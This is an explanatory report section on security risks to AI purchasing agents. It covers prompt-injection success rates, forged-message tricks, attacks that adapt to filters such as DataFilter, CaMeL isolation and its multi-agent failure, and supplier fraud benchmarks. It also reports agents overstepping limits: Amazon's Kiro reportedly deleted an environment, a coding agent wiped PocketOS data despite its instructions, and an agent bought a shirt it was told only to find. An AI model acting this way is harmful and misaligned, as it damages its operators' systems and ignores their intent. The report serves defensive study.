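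Attacks succeeded much more often when attackers could keep trying. Across all 21 scenarios, the first attempt succeeded 0% of the time against Opus and GPT-5.4 and 1% against Gemini. Within 15 attempts, the rates rose to 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8% respectively. In a smaller experiment, attackers who could use their earlier attempts and the replies succeeded in 13 of 36 cases, while attackers without that history succeeded in none. A dishonest supplier would usually learn less than these attackers did, because it would find out whether an order arrived but not why the agent had rejected an offer.

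Jain and colleagues also tried adding a paragraph to the defending model's instructions, telling it to trust the main text over later additions that contradict it. Successful attacks fell from 110 to 70 out of 270. In vendor assessment they fell from six to one out of 45, but these numbers are too small to be sure of the effect. A buyer could not apply this rule everywhere, since a supplier's genuine change of delivery date is also a later addition that contradicts the original.

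### Attacks outside the laboratory

None of these studies documents a confirmed loss through a purchasing agent. The real-world cases they cite mostly concern stolen data. Chang and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a 2025 vulnerability that could let a poisoned email extract sensitive data without any user action. Wang and colleagues list successful attacks on several commercial products, including Slack's AI assistant. Underhill (2026) reported in August, in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, that cybercriminals were developing tools aimed at AI agents.

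The lack of confirmed losses is only weak evidence of safety. Few companies let agents buy without approval, so attackers have had few opportunities. A successful attack could also be mistaken for a bad decision. If a hidden sentence steers the pump maker to an overpriced supplier, the three-way match will not flag the order, and people may not check an old PDF for white text.

### Could better models solve the problem?

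*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues that better models cannot eliminate these attacks. The paper rejects the usual view that prompt injection is simply an instruction hidden in data, because whether an agent should act on a message often depends on facts outside the message, such as who sent it and whether that person had the authority to make the request.

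Suppose the pump maker's agent receives an email saying that the purchasing manager has approved a rush order at a higher price. The manager may have approved it, or a fraudster may have written an identical email. If the agent cannot check the claim, it has the same information in both cases and must place the order with the same probability, *p*. The attack then succeeds with probability *p*, and the agent wrongly blocks the genuine order with probability 1 − *p*. The two error rates add up to 1, so an agent that stops 99% of such attacks also blocks 99% of the genuine orders that look the same.

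The reasoning is sound but applies only when the agent cannot tell the two cases apart. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that their proof does not show such cases always exist, because this depends on what the agent can verify. The pump maker could keep approvals in a system that outsiders cannot write to, and the agent could check it before ordering. The two emails would then no longer lead to the same decision. Some claims, such as a supplier's explanation for a delay, are much harder to check. A human buyer with the same information would face the same dilemma, so the argument does not show that agents are worse than people.

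The paper's experiments suggest that current agents often accept claims they cannot verify. The researchers gave an email assistant a task that did not authorise it to send anything, and had an attacking model write emails to make it send a reply. Unoptimised emails succeeded 0.67% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.6. The attacker succeeded in 96.7% of the scenarios when it had three separate runs, each with up to 15 rounds to revise its emails. The most common trick was to forge an earlier message from the user inside the quoted thread. The best of these emails also worked unchanged against other models, with success rates from 63.3% for GPT-5.4 to 92.6% for Gemini 3 Pro. Sending a reply is fairly harmless, though, and the assistant had no independent record of what the user had written, so a purchasing agent with access to an approvals database would have a better chance of detecting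 a forged message.

Detectors did not help much either. The researchers wrote 4,200 pairs of emails that differed in a single clause, in which one version claimed an authority that the other did not. Two detectors from Meta scored between 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Both versions read like normal business email, so a detector that looks for suspicious wording had little to find.

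Clear limits from the user were more effective. In another test, a colleague's email combined an authorised request with an unauthorised one, such as confirming a commitment to an outside vendor. GPT-5.4 carried out the unauthorised request in 34% of cases and GPT-5.2 in 65%. When the user stated that all external communication needed approval, the rates fell to zero for GPT-5.4 and 12% for GPT-5.2.

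### Filtering out instructions

A company can try to remove hidden instructions before they reach the agent's model. The simplest filter would delete every instruction, but business documents contain many legitimate instructions. For example, an invoice states when and where to pay, and a safety data sheet instructs workers to wear gloves.

DataFilter, built by Wang and colleagues, uses a small language model that takes the user's request and the outside text, and returns the text without any instructions that do not belong to the task. The researchers trained the model on about 19,000 ordinary examples, plus copies with attacks inserted at various positions. For structured data, DataFilter filters each field separately to keep the format intact.

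Across several benchmarks, DataFilter cut the average success rate of attacks from over 40% to about 2%. With the filter, GPT-4o completed 79.4% of ordinary tasks on AgentDojo, down from 81.4%. The filter added an estimated 4% to both the cost and running time of GPT-5.1. It works with any model, and a company can install it without redesigning its agent.

However, when Wang and colleagues tested DataFilter against a strong attack that adapts to the defence, the filter only reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 83%. The instructions that got through were often worded as a necessary step in the task. This is a serious weakness for purchasing, where a forged request to use a new bank account looks much like a genuine payment instruction. The filter can recognise that payment details belong on an invoice, but it cannot check whether the account belongs to the supplier.

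### Keeping supplier text away from the plan

A more drastic defence prevents the model that chooses the agent's actions from ever receiving the supplier's text. The best-known design is CaMeL, from Google DeepMind. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it divides the work between two models and an interpreter, the program that carries out the plan. At the pump maker, it might work like this:

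1. A buyer asks for 400 seals from the cheapest of three suppliers. The planning model receives this request but none of the quotations, and writes a short program that extracts the three prices, compares them and places the order.
2. A quarantined model, which cannot use any tools, reads each quotation and returns the price.
3. The interpreter runs the program. It labels every value with its source and with who may read it.
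4. Before each action, the interpreter checks these labels against the company's rules. A rule might forbid any payment to an account number that came from an email.

If a quotation contains a hidden instruction to email the pump maker's drawings to a stranger, the quarantined model may accept it but cannot send anything. The planning model never receives the instruction, so it cannot add that step to the program. *The LLMbda Calculus (2026)* gives a mathematical basis for the labels. Changing data that a system marks as untrusted cannot affect any value that the system's checks accept as trusted.

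Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks for teams of agents. CaMeL's protections reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Developers must also describe the format of each tool's results in advance, because the planning model writes its program before any results arrive. The loss of performance can be greater when an agent works by looking at a screen and clicking. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models in such a setting.

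CaMeL also gives up some of the flexibility that makes agents attractive. Like a reorder rule, the planning model's program cannot handle a supplier's offer to split a delivery unless it already allows for one. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian similarly object that strict isolation leads an agent to ignore genuine approvals that arrive by email.

CaMeL's protection can also fail when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. An instruction hidden in a database passed through the first two agents as untrusted data. The coordinating agent then included the summary in its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as trusted and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

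One proposed solution sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels, so that the receiving agent's planning model gets only the instructions. On the team version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and never with the separate channels. On AssetOpsBench, adding the separate channels reduced the task completion rate by another 3.2 percentage points.

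CaMeLoT adds a check of the whole plan before anything runs. It turns the planning model's program into a map of every path the program could take, and a standard verification tool looks for paths that break a rule. The pump maker could require, for example, that every payment come after a goods receipt. If the tool finds a violation, it returns the offending path so the planning model can try again. The map simplifies loops, so the check sometimes rejects a safe plan. Rules that depend on actual values, such as an invoice total, can still be checked only when the program runs.

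All these designs protect the choice of actions better than the information those actions rely on. One sample rule in CaMeLoT forbids sending money if the recipient or the amount comes from an untrusted source. The pump maker could follow this rule by taking the account number from its own supplier record and the amount from its own purchase order. But it must use outside information when it first places the order, because the price and delivery date come from the supplier.

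Foerster and colleagues use the term "branch steering" for one way of exploiting this. The attacker cannot add a step to the plan, but can supply false information that determines which existing steps the agent takes. If the pump maker's plan is to use its regular supplier when delivery takes less than ten days and a backup supplier otherwise, the regular supplier can keep the order by falsely promising delivery in nine days.

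## False information from suppliers

In a false data attack, someone plants a false statement that contains no instruction, intending an agent to act on it. For example, a supplier might falsely promise delivery in nine days.

### Attacks, mistakes and hard bargaining

In a false data attack, the attacker gives the agent untrue information, such as that a competitor has run out of seals, but leaves the decision to the agent. This differs from prompt injection, where the attacker instructs the agent, for example, to reject the competing offers.

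An honest error can do as much damage as a lie. If a sales clerk types "9 days" instead of "19 days", the pump maker's agent places the same bad order as it would if the supplier had lied. But honest errors favour the supplier only some of the time, unlike lies, and an honest supplier usually corrects them. A dishonest supplier can change its story once a check catches the lie.

Hard bargaining involves some deception. A supplier may say it cannot go below $38 a seal when it would accept $35. Buyers expect such bluffs and can test them with a lower offer. In the simulated negotiations of *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, AI buyers bluffed too, with high-demand buyers sometimes posing as low-demand ones to get better terms. A supplier goes beyond bluffing when it invents facts that the buyer relies on, such as a fire at a rival's factory.

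Some common cases are hard to classify:

- A certificate says that the seals withstand 150°C, but they failed a test at 120°C. If the supplier altered the number, this is a false data attack. If the laboratory mistyped it, it is an honest error. A brochure that only calls the seals "extremely heat-resistant" is ordinary sales talk.
- An invoice shows a fraudster's bank account in place of the supplier's. This is false data, because the invoice implies that the account belongs to the supplier. An email asking the company to change the account in its records also contains an instruction from someone with no authority to give it, so it can count as prompt injection as well.
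- A supplier sends 260 seals instead of 400. The short delivery may be a packing mistake or a breach of contract. It becomes a false data attack if the supplier knowingly writes 400 on the delivery note, or never intended to send 400 in the first place.

### Why separating instructions from data does not help

DataFilter removes instructions from a document, and CaMeL keeps the document away from the model that plans the agent's actions. Neither protects against a quotation that contains a false price or date but no instructions. CaMeL's quarantined model extracts "nine days" exactly as the supplier wrote it, and the interpreter correctly labels the value as coming from the supplier, but the label doesn't indicate whether the value is true.

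Lying is also simpler than prompt injection for a dishonest supplier. Hidden instructions to falsify information worked well in tests by Watson and colleagues, but a supplier writes its own quotation and can put a false figure in it directly.

To detect a supplier's lie, an agent has to compare the claim with information the supplier doesn't control, such as another company's price or a count in the warehouse. Some of these comparisons are possible only after the goods arrive.

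### A simulated year with dishonest suppliers

*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) had 18 models run online shops for a simulated year, five times each. Every agent started with ¥100,000 and could run up to four shops at once. It chose products, bargained with suppliers by chat, set prices and shipped orders. Its goal was to end the year with as much money as possible.

Of the 576 suppliers, 152 (26%) were fraudulent, and nothing in the supplier list identified them. A fixed program set each supplier's prices and decided which offers to accept, while a language model wrote the chat messages. This meant that an agent could not talk a supplier into an absurd discount. Each fraudulent supplier ran one of five scams:

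| Scam | Suppliers | How it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Membership fee | 31 | The supplier refused to sell until the agent paid ¥1,000 for member prices, which never came |
| Future discount | 31 | The supplier charged too much and promised a large discount on the next order, which never came |
| False urgency | 30 | The supplier invented deadlines and rival buyers to rush the agent into paying too much |
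| Short delivery | 30 | The supplier charged for the full order and sent 60–70% of it |
| Defective goods | 30 | The supplier sent goods that customers returned at least 40% of the time |

Suppliers running the fee, discount and urgency scams had minimum prices about 22% higher on average than an honest supplier's, but an honest supplier might still quote such a price. The suppliers that delivered too little or sent defective goods charged honest prices and behaved normally until the goods arrived.

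Every model bought from fraudulent suppliers at least once, but the share of spending that reached them ranged from 0.12% to 20.11%:

| Model | Average money at year end | Share of spending that went to fraudulent suppliers | Average amount paid to them per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | ¥1,431,000 | 18.48% | ¥689,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | ¥805,000 | 3.46% | ¥50,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | ¥702,000 | 16.59% | ¥536,000 |
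| Qwen3.8-Max-Preview | ¥416,000 | 6.13% | ¥58,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | ¥259,000 | 0.12% | ¥400 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | ¥1,100 | 20.11% | ¥13,000 |

GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most but ranked 16th of 18 at avoiding fraud. This was possible partly because the fraud figures count the full amount an agent paid rather than the amount it lost. An agent that pays ¥10,000 and receives 65% of the goods has lost about ¥3,500, and it can still sell what arrived.

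The same fraud could cost a manufacturer more. A shop that receives 260 phone cases instead of 400 can still sell the 260. At the pump maker, a missing seal can delay a pump's completion, and a defective one can make the pump leak at a customer's plant.

Fan and colleagues are mostly from Alibaba's Qwen team, which makes some of the models they ranked. The rankings show no obvious favouritism, since Qwen3.5-Plus came last for both earnings and fraud avoidance.

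### Fraud after the deal

Most of the money that reached fraudulent suppliers went to those that cheated after the deal. Defective goods accounted for 53.4% of it and short deliveries for the next largest share. The membership fee scam, probably the most conspicuous, brought in only three payments across all 90 runs.

Careful bargaining could reveal some of the scams. Suppliers running the fee, discount and urgency scams lowered their price by only 0.8–1.7% of the market price with each counteroffer, while honest suppliers lowered theirs by 3.9–9.9%. Suppliers that delivered too little or sold defective goods lowered their price by about 4.4%, which was within the honest range, so even a skilled negotiator could not have identified them this way.

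Evidence that suppliers had given false information arrived late, and agents did not always use it. In one run, a GPT-5.5 agent ordered 150 packs of ibuprofen and later received a notice that 103 had arrived. The notice did not repeat the quantity ordered, and the agent never compared the two numbers. The same agent bought 12 smartphones from another supplier. When it checked for returns, it found none on the four phones sold so far, so it ordered 20 more at a higher price. But customers took three to seven days to send goods back, and ten days later they were returning half the phones sold.

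Agents often went back to suppliers that had cheated them. Of 1,141 deals with fraudulent suppliers, 943 were for an item the agent bought from the same supplier more than once. For 17 of the 18 models, fraudulent suppliers also accounted for a larger share of negotiations later in the year. Poor record-keeping may be one reason. The software deleted old messages when an agent's input grew too long. Agents could save up to 20 notes, but only 2.1% of their tool calls involved these notes.

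The breakdown by scam mainly reflects two models. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 paid about 65% of all the money that went to fraudulent suppliers.

All the models contacted fraudulent suppliers roughly in proportion to how common those suppliers were, but differed in how often they then bought from them. Claude Opus 4.7 ordered from 4.0% of the fraudulent suppliers it contacted, and GPT-5.6 Sol from 31.7%. The records look the same whether an agent recognised a scam or simply stopped replying. Opus also closed only 74 deals per run, compared with 282 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it may have been more selective with all suppliers.

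### Large differences between runs

A model's average share of spending on fraudulent suppliers is a poor predictor of its share in any particular year. For 15 of the 18 models, the standard deviation of that share was larger than the average.

Qwen3.7-Max is an extreme case. On average, 9.85% of its spending went to fraudulent suppliers, but all of that went to one supplier in one of the five runs. That supplier received about ¥337,000, roughly half of what the agent spent that year. A company that chose this model because of its average could pay fraudulent suppliers nothing in a given year, or about half of its spending.

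The uncertainty also makes small differences in rank meaningless. GLM 5.2 spent 1.99% on fraudulent suppliers at its "high" reasoning setting and 19.68% at "max", but this difference could be due to chance. Five runs per setting are too few to conclude that more reasoning makes a model easier to cheat. The gap between the extremes is more convincing. Opus 4.7 placed one order with a fraudulent supplier in five simulated years, while GPT-5.6 Sol placed an average of 44 per year.

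### Fake awards and first offers

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) tested cruder lies in simulated markets for restaurants and contractors. AI agents bought on behalf of customers, and other agents represented the businesses. The researchers added fake awards, fake customer reviews or scare stories about competitors to a business's description. They also tried two prompt injections.

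The tactics had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them, although the more aggressive prompt injection sometimes worked on Gemini. GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, were much more vulnerable. Prompt injection often redirected all their payments to the dishonest business, and fake awards and reviews worked particularly well on the two small models.

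These models date from 2024 and 2025. The test was also easier than industrial purchasing, because the customers wanted particular dishes or services at a low price and an agent could safely ignore every award. The pump maker often can't ignore a certificate, because it may need seals that withstand a certain temperature. A closer comparison would have been a restaurant that lied about having outdoor seating when the customer had asked for it.

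Even the models that resisted manipulation strongly favored the first offer they received. Depending on the model and market, agents chose the first offer 60–100% of the time and the third almost never. Claude Sonnet 4.5 always chose the first in some conditions. A dishonest supplier can exploit this by replying quickly, and an agent that accepts immediately never receives the competing quotations that might expose a false price.

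When the number of businesses in the agents' search results rose from 3 to 100, the benefit to customers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. A purchasing company would probably do better to require a few quotations and prevent the agent from ordering until they arrive.

### Bad deals based on true information

An agent can also accept a bad deal when nobody has lied about the figures. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba as buyers and sellers of goods that cost $30 to make and sold for $60 in shops. Both sides knew these figures, but only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low. Both sides had instructions to reject any deal that would lose them money.

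Suppose the buyer expects to sell about 40 units. It can earn at most about $2,400, so it should reject a $2,500 contract for 60 units. The least capable group of models accepted loss-making contracts in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the most capable. Most of these deals came from two older models that do not reason step by step, GPT-4o-mini (36.2% of its negotiations) and Qwen2.5-14B (20.0%). In 109 of the 138 loss-making deals, the buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn.

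The tests left out the safeguards of live procurement systems to measure the models themselves, so the 19.2% figure is not an estimate of how often a real purchasing system would lose money. Even if the model is weak, a simple program could calculate the expected profit and block most of these contracts.

But that program would need true figures. If a supplier lies about how many seals it will send or how long they last, the calculation can show a healthy profit on a bad order. Similarly, the best models' perfect score shows that they can follow a profit rule when given the right numbers, but not whether they would notice wrong ones.

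### Are agents easier to deceive than people?

In business email compromise, a criminal takes over or imitates a company's email account, often to divert a payment to the wrong bank account. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3, 2026) received 24,768 complaints about it in 2025. Losses came to $3 billion, or about $120,000 per complaint, and IC3 ranks only investment fraud as more costly.

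The FBI received 22,364 complaints about AI-enabled fraud in 2025, with losses of nearly $893 million, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*. These figures cover all kinds of fraud in which criminals used AI, and they don't measure how often criminals deceive AI agents.

These figures don't show whether a purchasing agent is safer than a human buyer. The FBI counts complaints, so its figures leave out failed attempts and frauds that nobody reported. E-Commerce Bench reports a share of spending, but it tested only models, and human shopkeepers might have done better or worse with the same suppliers.

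Agents may be harder to fool than people because they can compare every invoice with every earlier one and don't get tired. The models in E-Commerce Bench almost never paid the membership fee, and the stronger models in *Magentic Marketplace* ignored most scare stories.

An employee can telephone a familiar contact or notice that a seal feels wrong, but an agent can do so only if the company has given it the means. Because many companies use the same few models, a fraudster can also test lies on a public model and send the one that works to all those companies, whereas human buyers differ in what they believe.

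Strong models seem good at resisting crude sales tricks but much less reliable against plausible claims that only an outside check could disprove. Human buyers also have trouble with such claims, so a fair comparison would give people and agents the same suppliers, records and chance to inspect the goods. The suppliers would also need to learn from failed attempts, unlike those in E-Commerce Bench, which used the same five scams all year.

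### What a three-way match would catch

The pump maker has a protection that the agents in E-Commerce Bench lacked. In the simulation, an agent paid the full price as soon as it closed a deal. The pump maker pays only after a three-way match of order, receipt and invoice. For an order of 400 seals, this catches some lies and misses others:

| False information | Does the match catch it? | What else could catch it |
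|---|---|---|
| The supplier sends 260 seals and bills for 400 at $38 | Yes, the invoice is $5,320 too high | A recount of the seals |
| The supplier agrees to $38 a seal and bills for $42 | Yes, the invoice is $1,600 too high | The original quotation |
| The supplier invents a shortage and quotes $46 a seal | No, all three documents show $46 | Prices from other suppliers |
| A certificate overstates the temperature the seals withstand | No, the quantity and price are correct | A test of a sample |
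| A fraudster puts a different bank account on the invoice | No, the match does not check accounts | A call to the supplier on a number already on file |
| The supplier promises delivery in nine days and takes twenty | No, the match does not compare dates | The supplier's past delivery times |

A purchase at the inflated price would cost $18,400, so the agent could place the order without approval and the company would overpay by $3,200.

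The match would have caught the missing ibuprofen in E-Commerce Bench, but not the defective phones. Even a short delivery can pass the match if nobody counts the goods. If the warehouse system copies the quantity from the supplier's delivery note, the receipt will show 400 seals when only 260 arrived, and all three documents will agree.

A supplier that learns the company's tolerance for small differences can overbill by slightly less than that amount. If the pump maker ignores differences of up to $100, the supplier can leave two seals out of every delivery and bill for all 400. Each invoice would be $76 too high, so the match would never stop a payment.

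## Permissions and delegated authority

The pump maker's ERP system accepts a $15,200 order for seals because the agent's account has permission to place one. It does not check whether anyone at the company wanted the seals. People use "authority" to mean the account's permission, the company's intent to buy, and at least two other things, so an agent can have authority in one sense and lack it in another.

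### Four meanings of authority

- Technical permission is what the software lets an account do.
- A business mandate is what the company has authorised someone to do, through its policies, job descriptions and spending limits.
- Identity is who is acting, for example a particular buyer or the purchasing agent.
- The user's intent is what the person who assigned the task wanted.

*Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The shop receives a valid access token, perhaps from an approval the user gave weeks earlier, and completes the sale. The shop cannot check the instruction not to buy because it is only in the agent provider's records.

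Similar mismatches can occur in a company:

| Act | What it has | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| The agent buys a shirt that the user only asked it to find | Permission, identity | The user's intent |
| A manager has the agent order from a friend's firm, although company policy requires three quotations | Permission, identity, the user's intent | Business mandate |
| A fraudster orders parts with a buyer's stolen password and stays within the buyer's limit | Permission | Identity, mandate, the company's intent |
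| A buyer asks for seals that the factory needs, but the agent's access to the ordering system has expired | Identity, mandate, the user's intent | Permission |

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) explains that authentication establishes identity and authorisation determines whether the rules allow an action. Software routinely checks both. It can enforce a business mandate only if someone has turned that mandate into rules, and most systems have no record of the user's intent.

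Permission for one step also does not cover the next. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that access to a document need not include authority to send it to anyone. The pump maker's agent may need to read a drawing to choose the right seal, but that is no reason to let it email the drawing to a supplier.

### The confused deputy

A "confused deputy" is a program tricked into using its powers on behalf of someone who lacks them. The term comes from Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, in which he tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers.

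Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run. They could name a file where the compiler would save debugging information. Tymshare had also given the compiler permission to write to any file in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The same directory held the company's billing records. One customer named the billing file as the place to save the debugging information. The operating system checked the compiler's permission instead of the customer's, so it let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

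In Hardy's account, the compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it but became unsafe when Tymshare gave the compiler the extra permission. The compiler then had "authority stemming from two sources", the customer and Tymshare, but could not specify which one it was using for a particular file.

A list of forbidden file names would have needed an update whenever someone added a sensitive file. Tymshare instead let programs choose between their two sources of authority, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred to use capabilities. A capability is a kind of digital key that identifies a file and allows a program to write to it. The customer would have given the compiler a key to an output file, but could not have given it a key to the billing file without having one.

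A supplier cannot place orders in the pump maker's ERP system, but an instruction hidden in a quotation may get the agent to place one. The ERP system then checks the agent's permission, just as Tymshare's operating system checked the compiler's. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes this problem as the unintended use of an authorized agent.

Surapani and colleagues list three differences from Hardy's case: a model's decisions are probabilistic and depend on its input, several people and programs may share the chain of authority, and the attacker's request arrives inside a document instead of as an explicit command. The last difference makes the agent harder to fix than Hardy's compiler. The compiler received the file name in a separate field, so its programmers at least knew which part of the input came from the customer.

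Capabilities could still help. The pump maker could give its agent a key that works only for one order of up to 400 seals from an approved supplier, so a hidden instruction to buy motors would fail. A key to the whole ordering system would offer little more protection than the agent's present account. Capabilities would not prevent false data attacks, and Surapani and colleagues found no agent framework that applied the capability approach throughout.

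### The procurement scenario in the Five Eyes guidance

In their May 2026 guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies, all from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, describe an imaginary company whose agent manages procurement approvals and communicates with vendors:

1. To reduce friction, the company gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contract files.
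2. It reviews these permissions only once, when it first deploys the agent.
3. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output and trust its actions.
4. An attacker takes over a low-risk tool that the agent uses, and thereby gains the agent's excessive permissions.
5. The attacker changes contracts and approves payments without setting off an alert.
6. The logs attribute these actions to a trusted agent, so they look normal and delay the discovery of the attack.

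A tool that looks up steel prices should be able to do no more harm than return a false price. In the scenario, the tool could also reach the contract files because it ran with the agent's permissions, so it was low-risk only if judged by its function alone. The company could have given the tool its own account with much narrower permissions.

The agencies call this a confused deputy, but their description combines two kinds of attack. In one, the attacker takes over the agent's permissions through a tool and uses them directly. In the other, the attacker sends the agent carefully written requests that trick it into misusing its permissions. Only the second exploits a confused deputy. Separate accounts for tools prevent the first attack, but to prevent the second, the company has to check whether each request came from someone entitled to make it.

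The guidance also gives a clearer example of a confused deputy. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks an update agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because it has write access to the whole file system, even though the employee has no right to delete them.

Access to contracts also weakens the three-way match between order, receipt and invoice. If an attacker changes the agreed price of seals from $38 to $46 in the contract file and the agent copies that price into its orders, all three documents will agree. The log would need to show which tool or message led to the change, since an entry with only the agent's name would not look suspicious.

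### The ServiceNow flaw

Many large companies use ServiceNow's software to handle internal requests, such as orders for computer equipment. In October 2025, Aaron Costello of the security firm AppOmni discovered that an outsider who knew only an employee's email address could impersonate that employee on the platform. AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October, and on 30 October ServiceNow fixed it for most of the customers it hosts. Customers who run the software themselves had to install an update.

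The flaw became public on 12 January 2026 as CVE-2025-12420, its number in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The CVE Program's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026) rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10 and classifies it as "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges". Two days later, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed no known exploitation. The Hacker News reported no evidence that attackers had used the flaw.

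Two authentication errors made the impersonation possible. A connection for outside AI agents used the same secret key for every customer, and it accepted an email address as proof of identity without asking for a second factor, such as a code from a phone. Neither error involved language models. AppOmni considered the risk from these errors alone "relatively minimal", because an attacker could only message support staff in another person's name and could not read the replies.

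An example agent that ServiceNow supplied with its AI software could create records almost anywhere in a customer's system. AppOmni showed that an outsider could pose as an administrator and have the agent create a new administrator account. The agent asked for confirmation before making changes, but in the same conversation, so the impostor could confirm them.

The full attack required both the impersonation and an agent without proper limits. AppOmni says a second authentication factor would have stopped the impersonation. Proper limits on the agent would have prevented an impostor from using it to create an administrator. A conventional program with the same access would also have been dangerous, but the agent made the attack easier by working out the steps from a plain-language request and carrying details between steps that the attacker could not see. The model carried out what looked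 like an administrator's request, so the attack did not depend on it misinterpreting the instructions.

ServiceNow replaced the shared credentials and removed the example agent. Customers can still build equally powerful agents, so AppOmni recommends reviewing new agents and switching off unused ones. AppOmni sells security software for ServiceNow agents and has a commercial reason to call this the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far. Its more modest claim, that agents amplify traditional security flaws, fits the evidence better. *AppOmni Uncovers Agentic AI Security Vulnerability in ServiceNow’s API and Agents* (Willing, 2026) likewise warns that a single wrong permission or shared credential can turn a trusted agent into a proxy for attackers.

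### The Amazon outage

An agent with too many permissions can do damage without an attacker. In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Amazon's AI coding agent, Kiro, had caused a 13-hour interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, in December 2025. According to GeekWire, the newspaper's sources said that engineers had let Kiro make changes and that it decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

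Amazon acknowledged an interruption but blamed "user error", specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions). It said the problem affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and led to no customer inquiries. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before acting.

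Amazon also denied the newspaper's report of a second AWS outage. A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

The two accounts of the December outage are largely compatible. The role allowed Kiro to delete the environment and, if the newspaper's sources are right, Kiro chose to do so. A senior AWS employee said that engineers had let the agent work without human intervention, which suggests that nobody reviewed the deletion. Amazon did not say in its statement whether anyone approved it.

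As Amazon argues, a person or a simple script with the same role could have caused the same outage. But a script deletes an environment only if someone wrote that step, whereas an agent can choose to delete one to fix a different problem. Broad permissions are therefore riskier for an agent, because the person who grants them does not know which ones it will use. Amazon responded by requiring a second person to review access to live systems, which is a sensible precaution whichever account is right.

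### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving each user or program only the permissions that its task needs. Surapani and colleagues apply the principle to agents at five levels. At the pump maker, these might be:

- Tools: the purchasing agent has tools for checking stock and placing orders, but none for changing a supplier's bank details.
- Steps: it cannot place an order while it is still comparing quotations.
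- Details of an action: it can order only certain parts from approved suppliers, up to a maximum price and quantity.
- Data: it receives a supplier's prices and delivery dates without the supplier's bank account number.
- Delegation: if it asks another agent to check a certificate, that agent can read the certificate but cannot order anything.

These limits are harder to set for an agent than for a conventional program. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) notes that a single set of permissions wide enough for all of an agent's tasks often exceeds what any one task requires. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends tying permissions to the current task instead of to a permanent agent identity. But Zhou and Zhang observe that the agent may discover which permissions it needs only after it has begun, and that different ways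 of doing the same task can require different ones.

The pump maker could let the agent read stock levels and quotations freely, then grant permission for one specific order after it has chosen a supplier. This would also block some useful actions. If the permission covers a single delivery, the agent needs new permission to accept a split delivery.

#### Short-lived credentials

A credential is a password, key or token that a program uses to prove its identity or permissions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise companies to replace permanent credentials with ones that expire when the job is complete, and to issue credentials for high-impact actions only when the agent needs them. A stolen token that lasts ten minutes and covers one order for seals will probably be useless by the time the thief tries it.

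Token expiry does not stop an agent from following a hidden instruction while its token is still valid. Surapani and colleagues also note that a token may outlast its task or expire halfway through. Frequent requests to renew permissions can lead people to approve them mechanically.

#### Checks at each action

If software checks an agent's permissions only when the agent starts, it may keep allowing actions after someone withdraws those permissions. Checking them before every action avoids this. For a purchase, the agent would propose an order, and a separate program would look up the supplier, part, quantity, price and remaining budget. The program would then place the order, reject it or send it to a human buyer.

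The check on whether an action is authorised should run outside the model. Surapani and colleagues accept that training makes models propose fewer unauthorised actions, but argue that an instruction to a model cannot guarantee compliance. *AI agents behaving badly* (2026), an article from the British accountancy body ICAEW, describes a coding agent that deleted the data of the software company PocketOS in nine seconds. The agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands that the user had not requested, but its permissions still allowed them.

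The best place for the check depends on what information it needs. Software close to the agent can compare an order with the buyer's original request, but the agent might bypass it by reaching the ordering system another way. A check inside the ERP system is much harder to bypass, but the only information available there may be that the purchasing agent sent an order for 400 seals. Surapani and colleagues recommend using several checks together.

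### Separation of duties

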